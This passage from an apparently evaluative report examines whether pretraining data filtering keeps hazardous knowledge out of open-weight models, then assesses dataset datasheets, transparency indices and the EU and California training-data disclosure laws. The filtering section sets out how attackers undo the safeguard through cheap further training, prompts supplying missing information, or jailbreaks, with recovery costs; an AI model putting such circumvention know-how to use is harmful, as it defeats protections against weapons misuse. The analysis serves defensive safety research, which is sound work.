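An attacker, however, only needs the model to be good enough for some purpose, not as good as an unfiltered model. Marosi and Antal's fixed target is closer to that situation. In one experiment, they withheld the training signal for the capitals of countries from a language model with 7 billion parameters, then restored it at different points in training. The model reached the target with 15% of the tokens needed from scratch when the signal was restored at one point, 11% when it was restored later, and 1.8% when it was restored at the end.

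A good model might learn anything faster, so the researchers also taught it a scrambled list of capitals. Starting from scratch, the model needed only 1.3 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled list as the true one. At the end of training it needed 12 times as many, so it must already have learned something about the true capitals. Marosi and Antal conclude that filtering "delays a capability" and that models need less data to regain it as they improve.

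### Ten times harder can still be cheap

Filtering looks strong compared with other safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to further training as models with the best protections added later. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, the advantage depended on how the data was filtered. An attacker needed 13 times as much data to restore medical ability after token removal as after unlearning with RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering, the usual kind of filtering.

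These ratios compare filtering with safeguards that fail almost at once, so even a large ratio can mean a small absolute cost. The further training in *Deep Ignorance* used about 0.055% as many tokens as pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing its filter would cost less than $100 in computing time for someone who already had suitable documents. That is probably too low for a complete recovery, since the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one after that much training. But O'Brien and colleagues themselves pointed out that anyone who could run 100 steps of further training could run thousands more for very little extra money.

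Marosi and Antal also tested filtering on a programming language. They removed all but 3% of the documents about Rust from a 7-billion-parameter model's training data. The Rust functions the model wrote compiled in 18% of attempts, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. They then trained the filtered model further on ordinary unfiltered text, equal to 13% of what it had already seen. Its rate rose to 37%, compared with 41% for an unfiltered model with the same extra training. Only about 0.2% of ordinary text was Rust, so the extra training included an amount of Rust equal to roughly 0.03% of the model's earlier training data.

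Finding good material may be an attacker's main obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues expected for weapons knowledge. This obstacle is much smaller for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

### O'Brien's reassessment

In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, worried that the paper had given "a too rosy picture" of filtering. The paper had reported that attackers could train the models further or put the missing information in a prompt, but it emphasized what filtering could achieve. O'Brien now thinks it should have stressed that filtering isn't enough for open-weight models.

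O'Brien also withdrew an argument, made in one of the paper's footnotes, that a model with a search tool would probably give an attacker little extra help because the attacker could use the same tool directly. The argument was reasonable for a chatbot that mostly answered questions, but O'Brien now thinks the paper based its reasoning too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025. By autumn 2026, O'Brien was getting enormous help from a group of Claude agents that ran experiments day and night, despite already knowing how to code. Similarly, an attacker who already has the right documents may gain a lot from a system that can read them, make a plan and carry out much of the work.

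This makes information supplied to a model during use a much more serious problem than it seemed in 2025. O'Brien now believes a robust safeguard would have to keep an open-weight model both from learning the dangerous knowledge and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. Nobody has shown how to do both in a way that survives further training. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but to fail as models become more capable.

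O'Brien worried that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. One person who replied questioned this because they had seen little sign of it from open-weight developers. Moonshot is the most prominent developer to advertise such a measure, and it published how much hacking ability remained.

### Can a model work out what it never learned?

When O'Brien presented *Deep Ignorance* in 2025, a reader objected that people had originally discovered all of this dangerous knowledge, so a model with a general scientific education and good enough reasoning might rediscover it. Developers could prevent this, the reader argued, only by removing the general science or weakening the reasoning, and either would make the model less useful. The reader acknowledged that language models had so far been bad at this kind of invention, but didn't expect that to reassure anyone about later models.

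Few studies have tested this idea, and the most direct test comes from chess. Marosi and Antal trained models on games in which no check occurred, then showed them other games up to the first check. Among the legal replies, these models ranked the player's actual move first in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all kinds of games.

That test assumes the model already knows which replies are legal, so the researchers also compared the same two moves across pairs of positions. In one position only the first move was a legal answer to the check, and in the other only the second was. The models that had never seen a check preferred the legal move in both positions for 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest. Models with the normal training did so for 93% to 97% of pairs. A model that ignored the board would prefer the same move both times and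 score zero. So the models that had never seen a check had still inferred much of the rule for answering one, and the larger ones had inferred more.

They could do this because other positions also contain evidence of the rule. Chess players aren't allowed to expose their own king to attack, even when they aren't in check, so ordinary games contain plenty of evidence about king safety. When Marosi and Antal also withheld the training signal from those related positions, the estimated contribution of the remaining data fell by 63%.

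Other skills were much harder to infer. SMILES notation writes molecules as text and uses matching digits to show which atoms join to form a ring. A model without any training signal for the closing digits gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. The digits are a convention that can't be worked out from general knowledge of molecules. But the probability rose to 0.36 two training steps after the researchers restored the signal.

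Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, found a similar pattern when they tested whether language models about the size of GPT-2 could discover the concept of zero. The models couldn't discover it unaided, even after training on ordinary language. But they improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples, and earlier language training roughly halved the number they needed. The protein models also seem to have inferred little. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data, the models' ability fell mainly for those families, so knowledge of the remaining viruses didn't make up for the missing ones.

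The only evidence from a very large model comes from Moonshot, and it is harder to interpret. According to Maier, Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability grew steadily during post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the growth to security material and tasks, which it then removed. After the removal, the model's score on the company's test fell from 90.5% to 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks in that test, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained.

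Most of that improvement may have come from general coding practice. But Moonshot apparently removed the material only from the later stages of training, so the model may instead have learned to make better use of security knowledge it had picked up earlier. If so, the improvement would be due to incomplete filtering rather than inference.

These results suggest that inference is a larger risk for skills that follow from other skills, such as hacking, than for facts that someone had to discover by experiment. A model can't deduce the result of a laboratory measurement from general principles alone, though it may be able to guess which measurements matter or how to fix a failed procedure. All of these tests except Moonshot's used small models, which are a poor guide to how well a leading system could infer missing knowledge.

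### Filtering as one layer of defence

A safeguard can be worth having even if a determined attacker can get round it. O'Brien and colleagues argued for several layers of protection, so that one can block attacks that get past another. They found that adding circuit breaking to filtered models made them more resistant to prompts containing solved examples and to direct interference with their internal activity.

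When a company keeps a model on its own servers, filtering also limits the damage if other defences fail. The company can block users from training the model on dangerous material and can monitor what they ask. A user whose jailbreak gets past the monitoring will get less from a model that never learned the subject.

A critic of filtering replied in 2026 that a company still has to stop its model from using dangerous information it finds online, and that monitoring good enough to do this would make the filter unnecessary. This would be convincing if monitoring were perfect, but O'Brien and colleagues expected some attacks to get through. A better objection is the harm to legitimate science, which led Anthropic to decide against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons.

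A low score after filtering is also weaker reassurance than it seems. Marosi and Antal compared models that scored close to the minimum on a withheld skill, and found that the higher-scoring of two models needed less training to recover the skill only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on how well a normally trained model was doing at the same stage was right 85% of the time. A company that wants to know how durable its filter is should therefore train the model on the missing material and see how quickly it learns.

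The best argument for filtering open-weight models' training data is that it gains time and makes the attacker find the data. Maiwald and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because their models needed data from a particular family of viruses to predict that family well. Restricting access to certain data could therefore protect a filtered model, but not one that had already learned from that data. This would work best for new data, since nobody can withdraw sequences that are already public.

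### The verdicts

The expectation that filtered knowledge would stay out of open-weight models *failed*. Further training restored nearly all of the missing ability in protein models and much of it in Marosi and Antal's language models, and filtering can't stop someone from supplying the information in a prompt. The more modest claim that filtered knowledge is harder to restore than knowledge removed after training *held*. Three groups found this in language models or chess models, although the advantage was sometimes small with ordinary document filtering.

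For models served by a company, the expectation *held in part*. Filtering reduces what a jailbreak can draw from the model's own knowledge, and users can't undo it if the company controls further training. It gives much less protection when the model can search the web or read documents users supply. It is *unsettled* how much filtering adds to a leading model's other defences, because no company has published a comparison of such a model with and without filtering while those defences were running.

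## Did voluntary dataset documentation change what developers do?

A datasheet can only affect a model through the people who write or read it. Gebru and colleagues used a comparison with electronics to explain why describing a dataset would help. A small variation in a capacitor may look harmless until an engineer puts the capacitor in the wrong circuit, and they argued that bias in a dataset can similarly spread through a whole system.

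The datasheet questions include who paid for the dataset, whether the people in it consented and can withdraw that consent, which tasks it shouldn't be used for, and who will correct errors. Gebru and colleagues advised creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, while they could still change their plans. They also opposed automating the answers, since creators would then no longer need to think about them. They warned that a datasheet could expose the dataset's owner to legal risk and did not prove what the dataset contained.

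By January 2020, some academics had released datasets with datasheets, and Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying out datasheets with product teams. A change in practice could mean that the documents exist, that they are complete enough to be useful, that they alter people's decisions about data, or that those decisions reduce harm, and each of these needs separate evidence.

### How many datasets have documentation

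The best evidence on how many datasets have documentation comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish datasets and models. It offers a template for a dataset card, a document similar to a datasheet. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 58.2% had a card, and nearly half of those cards were empty, which left 30.9% of datasets with any documentation. But these datasets accounted for 95.0% of all downloads.

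*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports an earlier count. In July 2022, 1,925 of the site's 6,758 datasets (28.5%) had a non-empty card. Over the next eight months, the number of documented datasets nearly quadrupled, but their share barely rose.

Popularity and documentation are clearly correlated, but these figures don't show why. A good card may attract users, or the creators of a popular dataset may get so many questions that writing a card saves them time. Well-funded teams may also be better at both attracting users and writing documentation.

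### What the documents leave out

Yang and colleagues checked whether dataset cards had any content in each of the five sections of the Hugging Face template. By that generous measure, cards were complete for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded.

In the top 100 cards, the general description took up 36.2% of the text and the account of the data's structure another 33.6%. The section on considerations for use, which covers social impact, bias and other limitations, took up only 2.1%. Creators were evidently willing to help people use their data, since a third of all the cards had a section on how to use it, which the template didn't ask for.

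Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, looked for particular facts rather than section headings. They turned the datasheet questions into a checklist and applied it to 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. Very few had more than half of the information on the checklist. The study first appeared at a conference in 2023, so it describes roughly the same period as the Hugging Face counts.

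| Information | Share of datasets that had it |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people had already used the data | 95% |
| What each item in the dataset represents | 92% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| Who funded the dataset | 6% |
| Whether any of the data is confidential | 4% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Ethical review | 1% |

Information about uses was the most complete part of the documentation, but almost all of it described what the data was good for. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had any information on whether those people had consented. Rondina and colleagues read only the page where users download the data, so they didn't count details in a separate research paper. That makes the documentation look somewhat worse than it was, although many users probably never open the paper.

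The information creators disclosed also depended on the website. Every OpenML and UC Irvine dataset had licence information, compared with 12 of the 25 on Hugging Face. All the UC Irvine datasets and 23 of the Hugging Face ones had links to papers or systems that used the data, but none on Kaggle or OpenML did. Rondina and colleagues noticed that information was common where a site's standard form had a place for it and rare otherwise. Changing the form may therefore achieve more than appealing to thousands of creators.

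People can still fill in a better form without thinking about their answers. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) warned that people tend to fill in datasheets and similar documents with standard text, without seriously considering the ethical issues.

### Engineers with and without a datasheet

Even a complete datasheet is only useful if someone acts differently because of it. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) tested this with 23 people working in or studying machine learning. Boyd asked them to plan a camera system for a chain of jewellery shops that would detect faces at first, and later recognise repeat offenders and identify suspicious behaviour.

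Every participant received 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had selected so that 89% showed people who appeared white and 71% showed people who appeared to be men. Boyd also gave a datasheet to 11 participants chosen at random. It included statements that the photographs came from a mostly white and male source and that the people in them might not have agreed to publication. The participants then thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they worked.

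Ten of the 11 people given a datasheet read at least some of it. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 who had no datasheet. Four of those seven raised their first problem while reading the datasheet. The result is only suggestive because so few people took part. If datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

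The recordings give a better idea of how a datasheet can help. One engineer joked through most of it, dismissing section after section as irrelevant to the task. Then the engineer reached a question about whether anyone had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Another participant was partly reassured by the datasheet's existence, which suggested that someone had already discussed the concerns. That participant kept reading critically, but a busier person might have stopped there.

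In interviews afterwards, everyone who had worked without a datasheet mentioned an ethical problem, three of them before Boyd asked about ethics. The datasheet may therefore have worked mainly as a reminder. Boyd suggested that just asking engineers about ethical issues during a project could also help a lot.

The experiment provides much less evidence about decisions. All four participants who considered replacing the photographs with a different dataset had a datasheet. But one participant without a datasheet considered stopping the project, and Boyd thought participants made too few decisions during the task to compare the groups. Noticing a problem didn't always lead to a sensible solution. One engineer planned to balance the dataset by darkening people's skin in the existing photographs.

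The experiment also took place in unusual conditions. It ran in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing. The task was an exercise, with no customer waiting for the result. Boyd's datasheet was also much more candid than most. Only two of the 100 datasets that Rondina and colleagues checked had any information on uses to avoid, so most engineers will rarely see warnings like Boyd's.

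Other research with practitioners shows more clearly why they want documentation than what it changes. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (2021) describes a study by Sambasivan and colleagues of machine learning projects in India, Africa and the United States. Data problems had wasted teams' time and effort and sometimes forced them to abandon data altogether. For *Healthsheet* (2022), researchers interviewed 21 dataset creators and users as part of adapting the datasheet to health data.

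When Gebru and colleagues tested their questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, even friendly teams were reluctant to answer the ones that outsiders would most want answered. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them through the other sections. After advice from outside lawyers, the researchers also removed questions that asked directly whether a dataset complied with regulations. They asked for relevant facts instead, so that teams didn't have to make legal judgments.

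### What the leading companies disclose

The developers of leading commercial models assemble most of their training data privately, so counts of public dataset cards reveal little about their practice. A better source is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. It scores companies that build large general-purpose models, called foundation models, on 100 indicators of what they make public. Its indicators cover many of the same facts as a datasheet, such as where the data came from and which languages it includes, though the index doesn't count datasheets themselves.

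| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public material |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports by the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports by seven companies, public material for six |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) published scores to encourage companies to share more. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reported higher scores in every area and suggested that the index had contributed to the improvement. Companies wrote their own reports that year and revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, but this was mostly about human labour, computing power and usage policies rather than the contents of training data.

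The average then fell almost to its original level. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, conclude that progress has "deteriorated", but the scores exaggerate the decline. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14, so the researchers had to find information about the other six themselves. Still, some companies became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

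Training data has been a weak point in every edition, so this finding doesn't depend on comparing scores between years. The next table covers two groups of indicators from 2025. The acquisition indicators are about how a company obtained its data. The properties indicators measure whether the company discloses the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to the data, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to recreate the data.

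| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral and xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the average for data properties would be about 8%. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek each scored 20% for publishing the size of their datasets, which doesn't show what the datasets contain.

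All three of those companies let people download their models, so open weights don't imply open data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But it also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model's weights, training code and data.

### Why public datasets and commercial models diverged

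The comparison with electronics works much better for shared datasets than for the private ones behind commercial models. A capacitor manufacturer publishes datasheets to help sell its capacitors to other companies. Someone who uploads a dataset to Hugging Face has a similar motive, since a good description helps people find and use it. But a company that trains a chatbot sells the model and is usually the only user of its dataset, so a public datasheet might help its competitors and critics more than it helps most of its customers.

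The index offers some support for this explanation. In 2025, the four companies that sold mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that served both businesses and consumers. On indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, they scored about five times as high. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more assurance because they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products.

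Effort is also part of the explanation. A template makes it fairly easy to describe a small dataset, but pretraining data may come from a huge number of web pages, and its collectors can't practically ask everyone who wrote them for consent or personal details. One company told Wan and colleagues that its team was too busy to prepare a report. But cost is a poor excuse for the richest companies, since IBM met every data indicator for a model that it says cost about $10 million in total, far less than a leading system costs.

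The legal risk that Gebru and colleagues mentioned in 2020 has become much more serious. Copyright holders have sued several developers, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. A published list of sources could help copyright holders decide whom to sue. Companies are secretive even about data they have paid for. Journalists have reported many licensing deals, but IBM was the only company to name its licensed sources.

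Competition gives companies another reason for secrecy. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies hide details of their computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage, and the same reasoning probably applies to data. The DataComp-LM experiments showed that better filtering could greatly reduce the computing power a developer needs, so a company with a good filter has a reason to keep it secret.

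These pressures don't fully determine what a company does. Wan and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the companies' own choices, since disclosure within the same industry ranges from almost everything to almost nothing. The companies that tried datasheets early also differ widely. By 2025, IBM had a perfect score on data, while Google scored 33% on data acquisition and zero on data properties. Microsoft, which had submitted a report in 2024, declined to take part. Google and Microsoft may still use datasheets internally, which the index can't measure, but that does little for outsiders.

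### Describing data and inspecting it

A datasheet contains what its authors know and are willing to write down. Boyd's experiment shows how much readers may rely on it. Boyd invented some details in the datasheet, including the name of the website the photographs came from. One participant planned to use that website's demographics to infer what sort of people the photographs would show.

Checking a dataset's description requires examining the data. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues estimated how many captions in the LAION datasets were hateful by running millions of them through a classifier. A description that covered only the datasets' size, sources and format could have been accurate without revealing the hateful captions.

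Writing a datasheet sometimes leads people to inspect the dataset. *The State of Documentation Practices* mentions researchers who wrote one for BookCorpus, a collection of books used to train early language models, and found copyright problems, duplicates and unmarked biases. Gebru and colleagues hoped for this kind of careful attention, but here it came from outsiders after the dataset was already in use.

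Outsiders can't do the same for most commercial models. At most two of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, IBM and possibly Writer, gave any third party direct access to their data. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate their models, which a company can measure only by searching the data. Public audits have therefore concentrated on datasets that their creators chose to release. Avoiding that scrutiny gives companies another reason to keep their data private.

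### The verdicts

The expectation that dataset documentation would exist *held in part*. Datasets with some documentation accounted for most downloads from Hugging Face, but more than two-thirds of the datasets there had none, and most leading companies publish little about their data.

Dataset documentation was much less complete than expected. Even for popular datasets, it usually lacked more than half of the information on Rondina and colleagues' checklist, and warnings about misuse were among the rarest items. Some dataset cards had text in every section, but that is a much lower standard than covering every item on the checklist.

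It is unclear whether documentation changes developers' decisions. Boyd's experiment suggests that a candid datasheet can help engineers notice problems sooner, but it was too small and artificial to show whether they would choose different data at work.

Whether documentation reduces harm is also unsettled. Neither the counts of dataset cards nor Boyd's experiment measured harm. A good test would follow similar projects with and without datasheets until people were using the finished systems, then compare the problems that arose.

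The strong expectation depended on developers across the field voluntarily documenting their datasets. That didn't happen, so the expectation failed, whatever later studies find about documentation's effect on developers' decisions. Gebru and colleagues thought companies might adopt datasheets partly to show they cared about transparency. More recently, Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure in many of the areas where companies are most secretive. They suggest considering whether governments should step in, as the European Union has done by requiring public summaries of training data.

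## Did legal disclosure duties achieve what voluntary documentation did not?

The European Union and California both require developers to disclose some information about their training data. The tests for voluntary datasheets also apply to these laws: whether the documents exist, are complete, and change developers' decisions or reduce harm. But both laws are mainly meant to help copyright holders and consumers, so a developer can comply without revealing much about hazardous content.

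### What the two laws require

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including an open-weight model, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The summary must follow the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

The first part identifies the developer and the model, and gives the types, languages and approximate size of the data. The size ranges are very broad, and the top one for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens. In the second part, which covers sources, developers must name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer. For data licensed from copyright holders, they only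 have to disclose that such agreements exist and what type of data they cover. They must also describe any user data and synthetic data. The third part covers how developers respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older models. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

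California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 3111*, developers must post documentation on their websites before they offer Californians a new or substantially modified generative AI system. The law also covers systems released since the start of 2022. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes the 12 topics that developers must cover:

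- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- how many data points there are, with ranges allowed
- what types of data there are
- whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
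- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Early versions of the bill would have required more. Legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" after objections about trade secrets and feasibility (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). The final law doesn't define "high-level" or provide a standard form for the summary.

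### From five summaries to eighty

The EU's disclosure duty produced few summaries of training content at first. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched company websites, model pages and technical reports for them (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four, from Hugging Face, Bria AI, the Swiss AI Initiative and SpeakLeash, a Polish-language project. They also found a similar but unlabelled document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI.

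More summaries appeared as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the AI Office gained its powers. A week later, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) updated an earlier count by the same research team, based at Trinity College Dublin. The lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 summaries, including at least one from each of the six companies that had none in January. It also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but don't have one.

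Some of the increase comes from new models and more thorough searching, since the summaries are hard to find. But the timing suggests that the prospect of fines did more to get summaries published than the duty alone, which had already applied for a year.

The law also reached companies that had volunteered almost nothing. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero for data in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and all three now have at least one summary. IBM had a perfect score in that index but has four models on the tracker's missing list. It may have published much of the information elsewhere, so a missing summary doesn't necessarily mean a company is secretive.

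The tracker grades summaries from A+ to F on transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find it and understand it well enough to act on it). The best of the 64 graded summaries came from small developers and public projects, such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. None of the six large companies scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness.

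These grades don't directly measure legal compliance or openness. Blankvoort and colleagues grade the form's optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a company could get a low grade without breaking the law. A high grade can also be easy to earn. Bria AI got a B+ and an A for a model trained only on licensed data, and the form requires very little information about such data.

### OpenAI's summary next to a datasheet

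OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is fairly typical of the large companies' summaries, with grades of C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The table compares it with some of the main questions in a datasheet.

| Datasheet question | EU form | AB 2013 | OpenAI's answer for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the data contain? | Types of content, languages and broad size ranges | Types and number of data points | Text, images, audio and video, all in the top size range |
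| Where did it come from? | Large public datasets and the most-scraped websites | Sources or owners | Common Crawl, and kinds of website |
| Did people consent? | Copyright opt-outs and use of user data | Whether there is personal information | Its crawler respects opt-outs, and users have privacy settings |
| How did the creators clean it? | Removal of illegal content | Whether and why they processed it | Filters for quality, safety and personal information, with few details |
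| What should nobody use it for? | Not covered | Not covered | Nothing |
| Was there an ethical review? | Not covered | Not covered | Nothing |

The biggest gap in OpenAI's answers is the missing list of websites. The form requires domain names, but OpenAI gave only categories, such as legal resources and "community and general-interest sites". A novelist or a forum owner can't tell whether OpenAI scraped a particular site. OpenAI also didn't specify which versions of Common Crawl it used, although the archive changes over time. The AI Accountability Lab had found both problems in other companies' summaries in August.

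Some of OpenAI's answers are confusing. It ticked "No" for training GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with the model, but "Yes" for interactions with its other products, and gave ChatGPT and Codex as examples. The "No" may be technically correct because the model had no public users before its release. But someone who read only that answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI didn't train the model on people's chats.

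OpenAI's dates are also puzzling. It told the EU that its crawling began around March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. According to Popular AI, its California statement dated the start of data collection to around 2018. The earlier date may refer to material from older web archives, but OpenAI didn't explain it.

Other summaries vary widely. The Swiss AI Initiative filled in every field for its Apertus models and marked the ones that didn't apply. In the Phi-4 document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

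The California statements tend to be even vaguer. Google wrote a single brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's statement more detailed than Google's or OpenAI's, and thought it tried to cover every required topic. But they judged that none of the three was specific enough to protect copyright or personal data, or to lead to changes in training.

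### What the summaries reveal about safety

In its EU summary, OpenAI reports that it filtered GPT-6 Astra's training data for safety and trained the model on scientific and technical material. The summary doesn't specify which subjects the safety filters covered, how much they removed, or how well they worked. A safety researcher couldn't tell from it whether the training data included thousands of papers on making viruses more transmissible or none.

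The EU form comes closest to covering safety filtering in its field on illegal content, which mainly concerns child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of copyrighted work. Even a poor answer there can be informative. For example, the AI Accountability Lab noticed that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. But the field doesn't require developers to mention virology papers or much of the toxic text that early filters were designed to remove, because both are legal.

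AB 2013's question about data cleaning is broader. A developer could answer it by describing a filter for dangerous biology content, but the law doesn't clearly require that much detail.

Voluntary research has revealed more than the summaries required by EU law. OpenAI's researchers described how the company filtered the data for gpt-oss, which the tracker lists among the models without an EU summary. Even a complete summary wouldn't have to include those details.

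The AI Act separately requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those from dangerous capabilities. Regulators may learn about hazardous training data this way, but the public won't necessarily find out.

### Are the details really trade secrets?

xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing AB 2013 against it. In a court filing quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company called the law "a roadmap" for competitors. It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. xAI claims that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak, and is too vague to follow.

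The DataComp-LM experiments are good evidence that information about training data can be valuable, because they showed how much computing power a good filter can save.

California replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions, which help people compare systems, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). But MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

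An appeals court heard xAI's case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November. One of its judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to block enforcement for now, so the decision will not settle the main constitutional questions. The law applies in the meantime, and xAI has posted a statement that names only broad groups of data.

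Critics argue that vague summaries defeat the purpose of disclosure. An illustrator who suspects that a company trained on their drawings needs to know whether those drawings were in the data. Shen and colleagues point out that this would require a way to search the dataset for a particular work, which neither law provides. As a partial solution, the European Commission recommends that developers voluntarily tell copyright holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular website.

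The trade-secret argument is strongest for the exact mix of data and the design of quality filters, but the EU form doesn't require developers to disclose either. It is much weaker for which version of a public archive a developer used, or whether they removed child sexual abuse material. The list of scraped websites is a harder case, because it could help both competitors and copyright holders.

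The risk of lawsuits also gives companies a reason to be vague. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer to break a disclosure law if complying would expose it to copyright or privacy claims. California would probably enforce AB 2013 through a law that allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, far less than Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### Enforcement so far

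The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That week the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The AI Office is also investigating compliance with the duty to publish summaries, according to the AI Accountability Lab. No fine over a summary had been reported by early December. California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

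Even an active regulator would struggle to check whether a developer's summary of its training data is true. The AI Office can verify that the developer has filled in the form correctly, but it doesn't check whether particular works were in the data. Outsiders can't reliably tell from a model's answers either, because a model may have been trained on a text without being able to repeat it.

Shen and colleagues draw a discouraging comparison with US food labels, which helped inspire dataset labels. Regulators tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Officials later abandoned random testing, even though measuring a vitamin is far easier than checking trillions of tokens.

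Disclosure rules can also backfire. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little. Stating that its datasets may include copyrighted and personal material protects a company similarly. The statement is probably accurate, but it gives the company no reason to collect less of either.

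Disclosure can change developers' decisions only if customers or regulators respond to it. Customers have few alternatives if nearly every good model was trained on most of the public web. Journalists and researchers could put more pressure on developers, but they would need more detail than most summaries contain.

### The verdicts

The expectation that legal duties would produce documentation was partly correct. Every large company that had no EU summary in January 2026 has since published at least one, which voluntary appeals had not achieved, but many models still have no summary.

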